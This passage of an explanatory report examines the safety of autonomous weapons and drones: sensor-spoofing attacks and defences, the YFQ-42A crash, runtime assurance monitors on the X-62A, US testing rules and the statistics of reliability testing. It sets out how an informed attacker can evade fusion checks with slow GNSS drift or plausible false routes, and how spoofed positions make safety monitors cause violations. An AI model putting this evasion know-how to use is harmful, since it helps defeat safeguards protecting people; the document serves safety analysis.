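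### How the defences fare against an informed attacker

Researchers have not tested most proposed defences against an attacker who knows about them. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on cars' sensors and found that papers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe. Most of the studies also used only simulation or recorded data.

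The best input filter that Cao and colleagues tried against the altered cone cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 66 per cent without affecting detection of ordinary cones. Retraining a network on altered examples brought the rate for another object down to 69 per cent. The researchers did not adapt the attack to either defence, and they note that attackers who know about such filters can get round them.

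Signal authentication lets a receiver check a cryptographic signature that an enemy cannot forge. Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker can still record genuine signals and replay them late, so that the receiver calculates a false position from signals with valid signatures. Lidars and radars can vary their pulses unpredictably to distinguish their own echoes from false ones, although stronger attacks have defeated some newer lidars. Authentication does not protect against a misshapen cone or an inflatable tank, because the light that reaches the sensor is genuine.

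Physical plausibility tests compare a reading with how the vehicle could have moved. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to detect a growing mismatch between satellite positions and onboard motion data. On one dataset, it detected both attacks within four readings. Combining readings over time is the right way to detect slow drift. In the drone example, genuine readings scatter evenly around the estimate, while the drifting ones are always about 2.8 metres to one side. Averaging 25 readings makes that bias clearly distinguishable from the noise.

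By then the false shift has reached 25 metres. If the attacker drifts ten times more slowly, the bias is ten times smaller and the test needs a hundred times as many readings, or 2,500, by which time the shift has reached 250 metres. A slower attack therefore produces a larger shift before it is detected, but at one reading a second this one takes 42 minutes, and many small drones cannot fly that long. Real tests are also less sensitive than this, because they have to tolerate harmless biases such as those from a badly aligned sensor.

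A better-informed attacker can avoid the mismatch. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false route can evade fusion checks if it matches the vehicle's real movements and the road network. To create such a route, the attacker usually needs to know where the vehicle is and where it is going.

A vehicle that detects an attack still needs to know its position. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that detected false lidar positions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Once it detects an attack, it switches to motion sensors until the attack ends. With the cheap sensor described earlier, whose acceleration error is 0.01 metres per second squared, the vehicle's position would be off by 0.29 metres in less than eight seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. A car can slow the growth of this error by counting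 the turns of its wheels, but a drone has no wheels.

### What carries over to weapons

The mathematics of sensor fusion applies directly to weapons, since a Kalman filter works the same way in a missile as in a car, and so does the problem of one object that deceives several sensors. The success rates do not transfer, because a car fails if its position is wrong by a metre, while a drone crossing open country can tolerate much more until it nears its target. The attack on Apollo also assumes that the attacker's car follows the victim for two minutes and measures the victim's position to within centimetres. Tracking a fast, low-flying drone that closely would be very hard.

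It is harder to judge how much an attacker would know about the target's software. Researchers could study Apollo for as long as they liked, whereas armies keep their weapons' software secret. But an enemy can recover crashed drones, and the altered objects often fooled networks they were not designed to fool. Drones may also have fewer sensors to compare. Khan and colleagues left drones out of their review partly because drones sometimes use simpler systems that depend heavily on satellite navigation and motion sensors.

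An adversary may want to hide a real target from a weapon or draw its attack to a false one. The rule for combining readings from two sensors determines which is easier.

| The weapon attacks if | To hide a tank, the enemy must deceive | To make a decoy work, the enemy must deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors detect a target | Either sensor | Both sensors |
| Either sensor detects a target | Both sensors | Either sensor |

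Requiring a weapon's sensors to agree before it fires protects civilians better, but it also lets an enemy prevent an attack by fooling only one sensor. A self-driving car can slow down and wait when its sensors disagree, but a weapon that holds fire leaves an enemy tank undamaged.

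## The crash of the YFQ-42A uncrewed fighter, 2026

A weapon with accurate sensors can still act wrongly if its software has incorrect data about the weapon itself. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A uncrewed jet crashed in the California desert shortly after takeoff. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the manufacturer's review traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

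The YFQ-42A is a collaborative combat aircraft, a drone that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. It is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. According to the Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, and the aircraft may then carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot has set.

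The published cause involves no learned component. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying and is separate from the mission software, the "AI pilot" that chooses manoeuvres. OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, had attributed the crash to a malfunction of the AI system, but the later finding does not support this.

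### From the crash to a missile launch

The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. It was the programme's first known flight accident, according to AIAA's *GA-ASI YFQ-42A CCA Prototype Crashes During California Test Flight* (2026). General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, the company changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May (Defense One, 2026).

General Atomics has not said how wrong the figures were, or whether the error was in the formula or its input data. The type had been flying since August 2025, so either the calculation had worked with earlier loads, an update had changed it, or the earlier errors had been too small to matter. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype. The company's drones have logged more than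 nine million flight hours, but the older drones did not carry this autopilot, so those hours are little evidence of its reliability.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, presented the crash as a result of accepting risk early. "We pushed the envelope, identified a risk, learned from the data," he said. Losing a prototype over a desert is better than losing an aircraft in service. But takeoff is a routine manoeuvre, and weight and balance are among the first things any pilot checks beforehand.

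In November the YFQ-42A, by then renamed Vengeance, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that it was the first aircraft of its class to fire one from an internal bay, and that the target existed only as data. When a rival drone, Anduril's YFQ-44A, made a similar shot in July, its software received a target track and an operator ordered the attack, according to The War Zone. Such a shot tests the data link, the release and the aircraft's handling, but not whether the aircraft's own sensors would have found the right target.

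### Why an autopilot needs the right weight and balance

An autopilot turns a desired motion into a movement of the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail. Air pushing on a panel produces a turning force, or moment, about the aircraft's centre of gravity. The resulting rotation speeds up at the rate

α = M / I

where M is the moment and I is the moment of inertia, which grows with the aircraft's mass and with how far that mass lies from the centre. The same panel movement therefore turns a light aircraft faster than a heavy one.

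The autopilot uses this equation to calculate the moment it needs, multiplying the desired angular acceleration by its stored value of I. If that value is wrong, the aircraft responds r times as strongly as intended, where r is the stored I divided by the true I.

Suppose the nose is 4 degrees too high, and in each cycle the autopilot orders a correction that would remove the whole error on the assumed aircraft. On the real aircraft, each correction leaves an error (1 − r) times the previous one.

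| Response of the real aircraft (r) | Error after one, two and three corrections |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2°, 1°, 0.5° |
| 1 | 0° |
| 1.5 | −2°, 1°, −0.5° |
| 2.2 | −4.8°, 5.8°, −6.9° |

Once r passes 2, every correction increases the deviation, although each would be exactly right for the aircraft described in the autopilot's data. The value would be about 2.2 if someone entered the masses in pounds and the software read them as kilograms. No published account suggests that this happened to the YFQ-42A. If the autopilot works from readings one cycle old, the limit falls from 2 to 1, so designers program smaller corrections to leave a margin. An error of a few per cent is then usually harmless.

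The position of the centre of gravity separately affects the aircraft's stability. When a gust lifts the nose, the wings and tail produce extra lift, which acts at a fixed point along the body. If the centre of gravity is ahead of that point, the extra lift pushes the nose back down. If it is behind, the extra lift pushes the nose up further, and the autopilot has to counter every disturbance. Some fighters are designed this way because it makes them more agile, but they depend completely on a controller with the correct values.

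Wrong values are more dangerous shortly after takeoff. The aircraft is slow, which makes its control surfaces less effective, and it has little height in which to recover. Takeoff speed also depends on weight, so an aircraft 10 per cent heavier than its autopilot has calculated needs about 5 per cent more speed to produce enough lift.

### A weapon that changes as it flies

The steering and release stages of any weapon depend on a model of the weapon itself, and that model goes out of date during the mission. Suppose a jet weighs 4,000 kilograms empty and carries 1,000 kilograms of fuel in a tank two metres behind its empty centre of gravity. A full tank moves the centre of gravity back by 40 centimetres. If the extra lift from a gust acts 50 centimetres behind the empty centre of gravity, it acts only 10 centimetres behind the actual centre of gravity at takeoff. As the fuel burns, that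 distance grows to 50 centimetres, and the jet's natural tendency to steady itself becomes five times as strong.

Firing a missile changes an aircraft's weight and balance instantly, while burning fuel changes them slowly. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kilograms. If one hangs two metres out under a wing, the autopilot has to hold the other wing down to balance it, then stop as soon as the missile is released. A central bay largely avoids this imbalance, but its doors have to open into the airflow before launch. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that General Atomics and the Air Force prepared for the November shot by flying with inert weapons, partly to check the aircraft's handling.

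Ice, battle damage and a missile that fails to release also change the aircraft, and nobody can enter those changes in advance. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in 2025 had a similar problem. Its software steered as if the boat were free to move, even though it was tied to a rope.

Software can check some of these figures against the aircraft's behaviour. With 20,000 newtons of thrust, a 5,000-kilogram jet should gain about 4 metres per second every second on the runway, ignoring drag. If it gains only 3.6, it probably weighs about 5,500 kilograms, and the autopilot could abandon the takeoff. This check would catch a wrong weight or weak thrust, but not a misplaced centre of gravity, which shows up only when the nose starts to lift. An autopilot can also keep updating the figures in flight, but this takes time and deliberate manoeuvring, and the autopilot would use any wrong estimate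 to control the aircraft.

### Mission software from other companies

The YFQ-42A's mission software, Sidekick, comes from a different company, Collins Aerospace. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours in which Sidekick flew the aircraft while an operator sent it mission-level commands. Sidekick connects to the flight controls through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government standard for how such programs exchange data with an aircraft. The Air Force can in principle replace Sidekick with another supplier's program without changing the aircraft, the autopilot or the radio links.

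This separation has a real safety benefit, because engineers can correct an autopilot without rewriting the software that plans the mission. But the two programs still depend on each other's behaviour. After a swap, testers need to check at least the following, besides whether both sides read the messages in the same way:

- whether the new program asks for sharper or more frequent manoeuvres than the old one, and so takes the autopilot into conditions that nobody has tested, such as a hard turn with full tanks and one missile gone
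- whether its commands still arrive on time when the computer is busy
- what the aircraft does if the program stops in the middle of a turn
- whether it keeps to the pilot's limits on firing in the same way as the old program did

Changing the autopilot can also disrupt the mission software. If engineers trained that software in a simulator of the aircraft with its old autopilot, a corrected autopilot that responds faster creates a distribution shift, even though the aircraft flies better.

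### Runtime assurance, step by step

Engineers want a protection that works regardless of which mission program is running. One approach, runtime assurance, puts a simpler, checked monitor between the main controller and the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which in its simplest form has four steps.

1. The main controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes a command.
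2. The monitor takes the aircraft's measured position, speed and attitude, and predicts whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits if the command went ahead.
3. A switching rule passes the command on if the answer is yes and blocks it if the answer is no.
4. If the rule blocks the command, a backup controller flies a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and pulling up, until the aircraft is safe again.

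US F-16s have carried such a system since 2014 to keep them from hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

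The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. If an aircraft is descending at speed v and can accelerate upwards at a, it needs a height of at least

h = v² / (2a)

to stop descending. At 100 metres per second and 20 metres per second squared, that is 250 metres. An aircraft 200 metres above its floor has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking one.

The monitor needs no information about how the main controller works, so Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers need not verify the monitor again each time they change the main controller. That would be a great advantage for exchangeable mission software and for learned components that nobody can check line by line. The argument holds only while the aircraft itself stays the same, because the monitor's predictions come from a model of the aircraft. The tutorial says the guarantee is void if the aircraft differs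 significantly from that model.

### The X-62A, from dogfights to live sensors

The best-known test of learned flight controllers took place on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Learned controllers first flew it in late 2022. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the software learned to fight in "billions" of simulated engagements. Those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the live fights.

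In 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s and came within 2,000 feet of them. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots aboard never had to switch the AI off. It also reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and Breaking Defense (2024) says the team sometimes revised the software within a day. The record is impressive, but the flights tested a series of different programs. Even if one unchanged program had flown all 21 flights without trouble, safety pilots might still have to switch it off as often as once in eight flights.

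In September 2024 a new kind of runtime assurance flew on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that blends in the backup gradually instead of switching to it:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin that the monitor predicts along the backup manoeuvre, and β sets how early the monitor intervenes. With β at 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control when h is 3, 37 per cent when h is 1, and all of it when h is 0. For limits on height and airspace, the backup was a level turn back the way the aircraft had come.

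A human pilot flying the aircraft deliberately tried to break the limits, and the monitor passed all 14 tests over five flights. For example, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In a test with a limit of 4 g, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. Designers can allow for this delay by setting the monitor's limit slightly inside the real one.

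These flights did not use the monitor with a learned controller. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), paired it with a neural network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

By April 2026 the X-62A was flying on live sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights, where earlier tests had used simulated target data. The company does not give the number of attempts. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in a parallel programme, engineers installed another company's AI agent and tested stronger rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. The test flights still carry a safety pilot,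 according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

### When the monitor shares the error

An error like the YFQ-42A's could cause a monitor to fail as easily as an autopilot. Suppose the wings in the earlier calculation can produce at most 150,000 newtons of lift, and the monitor uses a mass of 5,000 kilograms for the aircraft. After subtracting gravity, this gives the upward acceleration of 20 metres per second squared and the stopping height of 250 metres. If the aircraft's mass is actually 6,000 kilograms, the acceleration is only 15 metres per second squared and the stopping height is 333 metres. The monitor would order the pull-up at 250 metres above the floor, and the aircraft would descend 83 metres below the floor even if it executed the manoeuvre perfectly.

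Designers can assume the heaviest possible aircraft, but the monitor will then usually intervene sooner than it needs to. It is not publicly known whether the YFQ-42A had such a monitor. If it did, the aircraft had very little height for a backup manoeuvre so soon after takeoff.

A wrong position is worse, because the monitor may then cause the violation it is meant to prevent. In the earlier example, a spoofer shifts a drone's apparent position 30 kilometres east. If the drone is inside a permitted area 25 kilometres wide, 10 kilometres from the eastern edge, it appears to be 20 kilometres outside. The monitor turns it west until the reported position is back inside, by which time the drone is 5 kilometres beyond the western edge.

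Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, examined this kind of dependence for a planned test in which a neural network would fly in formation with a crewed jet. The design had three layers of protection: a monitor for collisions and airspace, a set of automatic trips that hand the aircraft back to the pilot if it exceeds limits such as speed or angle of attack, and the safety pilot. All three work from a synchronised input, and the analysis lists loss of GPS and sensing among the common causes of danger. The pilot can also look out of the window, but an uncrewed fighter lacks that independent source of information, so its monitor needs sensors of its own, such as a separate altimeter, to provide comparable protection.

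### Why no monitor can check whether a target is lawful

Runtime assurance suits limits on altitude, speed and airspace because engineers can write each limit as a formula over quantities the aircraft measures, such as "height minus floor must not fall below zero." Whether an attack is lawful depends on questions such as whether a soldier is surrendering, what a building is used for today, and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. No instrument measures these, and the last is a judgment on which reasonable commanders differ.

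The monitor is the difficult part, since the backup is simply to hold fire. A program that could recognise surrender would almost certainly be another learned component, about as hard to verify as the one it supervised. If engineers had trained both on similar pictures, both might miss the same white flag.

Simple checks can still prevent some unlawful attacks. A monitor can block a launch outside a set area or time, or within 500 metres of a listed hospital, but it cannot protect a hospital missing from the list.

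## The US testing rule for autonomous weapons, and how much testing can prove

A monitor can keep an aircraft above a minimum height, but confidence that a weapon will attack the right things has to come largely from tests. The main US rule on those tests is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, but sets no minimum number of tests. Demonstrating the low failure rates that people would want from an autonomous weapon takes thousands of tests.

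### What the directive requires

The directive applies whether a weapon uses learned components or fixed rules, and its testing requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must verify that they built the weapon to its specification, validate that it does its job, and test it under realistic conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense also wants an "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning unexpected behaviour that may appear only when the parts work together.

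The main aim is to prevent unintended engagements, which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Its definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, so a weapon that attacks an inflatable tank can have failed even though every part worked. But developers need only reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive gives no figure for those levels and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the choice of minimum thresholds.

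Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that tests have assessed reliability under realistic conditions and that someone will monitor the weapon in service. Several groups of weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects. A new weapon used the way Patriot was used in automatic mode would probably be exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases, but not the testing requirements.

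Changes made after a weapon's first operational test require appropriate testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, can order tests of each new operating state, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole weapon. Changes to these transitions are the right thing to look for, since a change of state made a Patriot launcher fire at the F/A-18 in 2003.

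The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already called for rigorous verification and realistic tests. Scharre (2023), an analyst who annotated the new version, points out that measures once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. He calls the new requirement softer. It is also more accurate, because no number of tests can ensure that a weapon will never fail.

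### A rule under revision and a smaller test office

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of military AI and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. Public sources do not show whether the Pentagon has issued the revision, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine with confidence. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, parts of which may stay classified.

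A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rapid update. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a bill that would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the House version is less specific and that it was uncertain whether the Senate text would win final passage.

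The Senate draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. But the administration's budget request that year cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already told the office in May 2025 to drop any function not required by law and to reduce its civilian staff, according to *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. His memorandum left the office with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff.

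A statute still requires the office to approve operational test plans for major programmes. Only the directive requires it to set standards for collecting data on autonomous weapons in service, so that work may be easier to drop. The cuts matter more for autonomous weapons than for ordinary ones because several of the retesting requirements take effect only "as directed by" DOT&E. If its staff don't have time to examine an update, they might not order a retest.

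Other oversight is also limited. Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. But 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

### Three thousand launches without a failure

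Suppose that a weapon fails on each launch with probability p, and that the launches are independent. The chance of n launches in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean run happen less than one time in twenty. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is approximately p = 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

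| Failure rate to be shown | Launches needed with no failures | Launches needed with one failure | Time for the clean run at ten launches a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1 month |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 8 years |

If each launch destroys a $50,000 drone, the tests in the middle row would cost $150 million in drones alone. Self-driving cars pose the same problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that these cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at this level of confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

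A system can pass every test and still have a high failure rate. The 14 successful tests of the X-62A's safety monitor are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five. A reliable weapon can also fail a demanding test. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the requirement in the middle row, has about a one-in-four chance of at least one failure in 3,000 launches.

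Testers can get by with fewer launches if they use what they already know. Physics may rule out some failures, and a near miss can reveal a weakness before it causes a failure. But this requires understanding how the weapon fails, and testers understand that least for learned components. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

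### Why the trials have to resemble use

A weapon might meet ten conditions that affect how it works, such as light, weather, terrain, range, target type, camouflage, temperature, jamming, link quality and its own speed. If each has only three levels, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Testing each combination once, at ten launches a day, would take about 16 years. A single success would also be very weak evidence that the weapon is reliable in that combination, because a weapon that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test.

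Testers do not always have to try every combination. If they draw 3,000 trials at random from the conditions the weapon will meet in war, with the same frequencies, the 3/n formula holds for any number of combinations. But nobody knows those frequencies. A test range has only its own weather, terrain and targets, and the next war may be fought somewhere with different ones.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers make 100 launches a day for 30 days without a failure, but each day's weather alone determines whether the weapon works. They have run closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10. Using only one production batch or one expert crew causes the same problem.

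An enemy can deliberately break the assumption that conditions in war are random, as they are in the trials. Suppose a weapon works in all but one of 59,049 equally likely combinations of conditions, and always fails in that one. Three thousand random trials would have only about a one in twenty chance of including the bad combination, so the weapon would probably pass. Passing it would be reasonable if conditions in war were also random, because it would fail only about once in 59,049 launches. But an enemy who discovers the bad combination can create it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100 per cent without any change to the weapon.

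Testers can ask a team to play the enemy and look for such weaknesses. This is the best available substitute, but it produces a list of weaknesses rather than a failure rate. If the team finds none, the testers know only that those people, with that equipment and that much time, could not defeat the weapon.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Strictly, an updated weapon is a new weapon with no trials. Engineers can often justify carrying over some evidence from the old version. If they correct one written rule and can show that nothing else uses it, most of the old trials still count. Retraining a neural network may change its response to any image, so engineers can't isolate the change in the same way.

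A developer who updates the software every month and manages ten test launches a day gets about 300 trials of each version. Without evidence from earlier versions, the developer cannot show that any release fails less often than about 1 in 100. Replaying stored data through the old and new software is cheap and catches many changes, but it leaves out how the new output would change the weapon's flight and therefore its next image.

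Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can pass its review for fielding only after tests have shown that people can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement makes sense when an enemy adapts every few weeks, but each correction weakens the evidence behind the original approval. The directive requires a new senior review only if an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, and it does not define "substantially".

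According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth ordered in September 2026 that existing test results from other parts of the department be used to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The order has a good reason, because repeating an identical review wastes time while drones are attacking bases. But the Bumblebee interceptor had more trouble against a background of trees than against sky, so "the same use" at another base may be a different test. If a network has been retrained, people may also need to run the tests to find out whether the change was material.

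### Why evidence about the parts does not add up

It would be much cheaper to test each part thousands of times on a bench and calculate the reliability of the whole. The series formula does that calculation on the assumption that parts fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

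Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, working separately. The task was a simplified missile defence problem, in which a program receives radar reflections and decides by fixed rules, without machine learning, whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs.

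Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly than others, so different programmers made mistakes on the same ones without copying one another.

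The result is limited to this one problem, and professional teams using different methods might share fewer errors. Several programs voting can also still be more reliable than one. But the experiment shows that programs can't be assumed to fail independently just because different people wrote them. The same caution applies to neural networks trained on similar pictures.

Thousands of bench tests on each stage separately would also leave the interactions between stages untested. The loitering munition described earlier has eight stages, which form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three.

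Evidence about a part also depends on assumptions that may never have been written down. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because its guidance units ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. The software had worked well, but that record applied only to Ariane 4's flight conditions. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the space reserved for it. The backup unit ran the same program and had shut down a fraction of a second before the main one.

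### Simulation and tests of every pair

A simulator makes it practical to test every combination. If a run takes one minute, 100 computers can work through all 59,049 in about ten hours. Simulation can also cover situations too dangerous to stage, such as a boat stopping in front of thirty others. It is an excellent way to find failures, but its evidence that failures are rare is only as good as the simulator. If the simulator omits something that makes the real weapon fail once in 200 launches, a million clean runs provide no evidence about those failures.

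*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on a physical version revealed gaps. Live tests are therefore necessary to check the simulator. For close-range missile defence, the US Navy runs these tests on an old, remotely controlled destroyer, because firing missiles at a crewed ship would be too dangerous. As simulators improve, testing depends more on the few sources of real data like this ship, but GAO found that the Navy had no clear plan to replace the ageing ship's abilities.

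Testers can also choose live trials so that every pair of levels from two different conditions occurs at least once, because many software faults appear when just two conditions coincide. Ten conditions with three levels each give 405 such pairs. Each trial covers 45 of them, and 15 well-chosen trials are enough to cover them all. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn and colleagues examined records of faults in four kinds of software. One or two conditions were enough to trigger between 70 and 97 per cent of the faults, and none needed more than six.

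Testing every pair of conditions takes 15 trials instead of 59,049, and the method would suit the drone boats, whose faults may have involved a mode and a message. But it finds a fault only if the pair reliably triggers it. If snow and low sun together make a recogniser fail one time in ten, the recogniser will probably pass a single trial with both. Kuhn's records also came from conventional software, such as that used in medical devices and a web browser, whereas a neural network's mistakes may depend on many features of an image that nobody has listed as conditions.

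### Hazard analysis of control loops

Leveson later developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the harm to be avoided rather than from broken parts. Analysts draw every controller in the system, human or automatic, with the commands it gives and the information it receives. They then ask how each command could cause harm even when all the equipment is working. A command can do so in four ways, which earlier cases illustrate.

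- Nobody gives a necessary command. On the night of the Gettysburg's attack, it was the order to hold fire.
- Someone gives a command when it is dangerous. "Bring your launchers to ready" was safe in one Patriot mode and fatal in another.
- A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. A drone boat went into autonomous mode while still under tow.
- An action stops too soon or lasts too long. The Gettysburg's radar coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the cruiser fired.

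Finally, the analysts look for reasons each of these might happen, such as a missing display or an out-of-date position. Leveson reports that when analysts applied STPA to the US ballistic missile defence system, they found so many ways it might launch an interceptor by accident that the government delayed deployment by six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, which is strong evidence that STPA finds problems that tests of individual components miss.

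Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a related method for tracing a fault through the decisions of a person and a machine working together. In their hypothetical example, a program advises air traffic controllers on landing order. If its advice is too hard to understand in time, the controllers may start to ignore it or follow it blindly. Tracing the fault backwards leads to unfamiliar data or to advice that changes with every small change in the input. Designers can reduce the second problem by having the next stage ignore small fluctuations.

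Both methods can start before the weapon exists, when changes are cheap. Neither gives a probability or can show that the list of dangers is complete, and two teams may well produce different lists.

### Formal proof of some components

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property for every input, which no number of trials can do. Engineers have proved properties of flight software, operating systems and communication protocols. The engineers of the debris-catching arm wrote 20 requirements, proved some properties in advance and used monitors to check others during operation. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced.

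Researchers can also prove properties of small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks designed to help uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. They proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found that one network broke a different requirement on an input that random tests might have missed for years.

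More computing power will extend these methods to larger networks, but someone still has to specify the property to be proved. As with runtime assurance, that property has to be a formula over measured quantities, and nobody can write one for "this is a tank and not a harvester". A proof also doesn't establish that the network's inputs are accurate. If collision-avoidance software receives a spoofed position for the other aircraft, the network can follow its proven rule and the aircraft can still collide.

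The parts of a weapon best suited to proof are therefore its written rules, such as a rule that no message can start autonomous mode during a tow, or that a launcher in standby can never fire as a direct result of becoming ready. Faults of the kind these rules forbid have caused deaths and capsized a boat, so proving that the rules hold could make weapons considerably safer, even if nothing is proved about the recogniser.

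### Safety arguments and their weak points

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For example, the claim that a drone will not attack outside its area might rest on the claim that its position is correct to within 50 metres, which rests on the claim that no one is spoofing its satellite signal. A reviewer can then ask what supports that last claim. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater inspection vehicle whose developers used this kind of argument to connect proofs about its sonar-reading networks with simulations and live monitoring.

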